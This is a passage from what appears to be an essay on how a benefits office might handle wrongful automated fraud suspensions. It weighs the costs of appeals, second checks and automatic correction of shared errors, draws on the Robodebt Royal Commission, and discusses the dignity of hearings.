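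If the benefit is £800 a month, the cost in fraud is:

135 × £800 = £108,000 for each month's cases

The office might recover some of this later. Halving the time for the check would halve the cost. If the second official also wrongly cleared one fraud in ten, about 14 people would keep collecting a total of around £11,000 a month.

But the second rule also spares 84 more honest claimants from suspension, who together would lose £67,200 for each month their payments were stopped. By the end of the second month, these claimants would have lost more under the appeals system than the frauds would have gained under the second rule. An office that considers wrongful suspension worse than missed fraud has even more reason to prefer the second rule.

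The office would also need to hire a fifth reviewer to do the checks. At 45 minutes each, 275 cases take about 206 hours, and the four current reviewers have only 105 hours to spare.

A cheaper option is to keep paying only those who appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. In the benefits office, paying those who appeal would let 35 honest claimants avoid a month without income while they wait for an answer, but it would not help the 105 who never appeal.

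### Correcting everyone with the same error

Suppose 60 of the 140 wrong suspensions happened because one large employer sent its payroll records six weeks late. At the rates above, 15 of these people appeal and 12 win. The office now knows about the late records, but payments to the other 48 people are still suspended. It should not wait for each of them to write in with the same explanation.

The office could instead search for everyone it suspended because of those records and restore all 60 payments. If ten fraudulent claimants also worked for that employer, paying them would cost £8,000 a month until an official had checked them. Leaving the 48 suspended would deprive them of £38,400 a month.

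Automatic correction works only if the office can identify a shared cause. If the software has confused a claimant with someone of the same name, she may have to point this out herself. The office is also likely to discover many shared causes through appeals, so it needs both appeals and automatic correction. It could adopt a rule that after three successful appeals for the same reason, it searches all open and recent cases and stops suspensions for that reason in the meantime. This works only if someone senior sees the pattern. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended setting up a system to bring significant tribunal cases to senior officials and publishing important first-level decisions.

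Robodebt's aftermath shows roughly how much it matters whether people have to come forward. The government promised refunds to everyone who had repaid a debt based on averaging, whether or not they had complained, and about 381,000 people got money back. The 2026 compensation was only for people who registered. According to Garbutt-Young, about 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people did. Some of those affected may not have been eligible, so this isn't a true take-up rate, but some people certainly lost money by missing a registration deadline.

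### Dignity and the work of appealing

Appeals may be worth having even if they rarely change the outcome. Suspending someone's payments for fraud accuses her of dishonesty, and a hearing treats her as a person who can answer the accusation, because an official has to listen and respond to her. Davidovic's purpose of democratic engagement supports this argument. A claimant who loses may still care that someone heard her, whereas automatic correction can restore her payment without anyone learning her side of the story.

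One objection to relying on appeals is that they make the harmed person do the work of correcting the office's mistake. That person has to find payslips and wait on the phone, and may have to explain private matters to a stranger. The Royal Commission into Robodebt found that the process was stressful and time-consuming even for people who could prove they owed nothing, and that the scheme made many people "feel like criminals". The burden is also heaviest for people least able to manage it, such as those who are ill or have no internet access.

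The case for asking a claimant to supply evidence is weaker when the office already has it or could easily get it. For example, asking her for payroll records that the office can demand from her employer does nothing for her dignity. The office has a better reason to ask her why two figures differ, because she may be the only one who knows.

A hearing must also be able to change the decision. If officials uphold every suspension whatever the claimant says, the hearing is a pretence that she would be right to resent. The dignity argument is sound if appeals rarely succeed because nearly all the decisions were correct. But when people lose because they can't meet the burden of proof, as with Robodebt, offering an appeal mostly helps the agency defend itself.

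The dignity argument doesn't require the claimant to start the process. After obtaining the employer's records, an official can phone her before the payment stops, tell her what the software found and ask for her side. Some people won't want to talk about their lives with another official, and they should be able to decline the call without the office treating their silence as proof of fraud.
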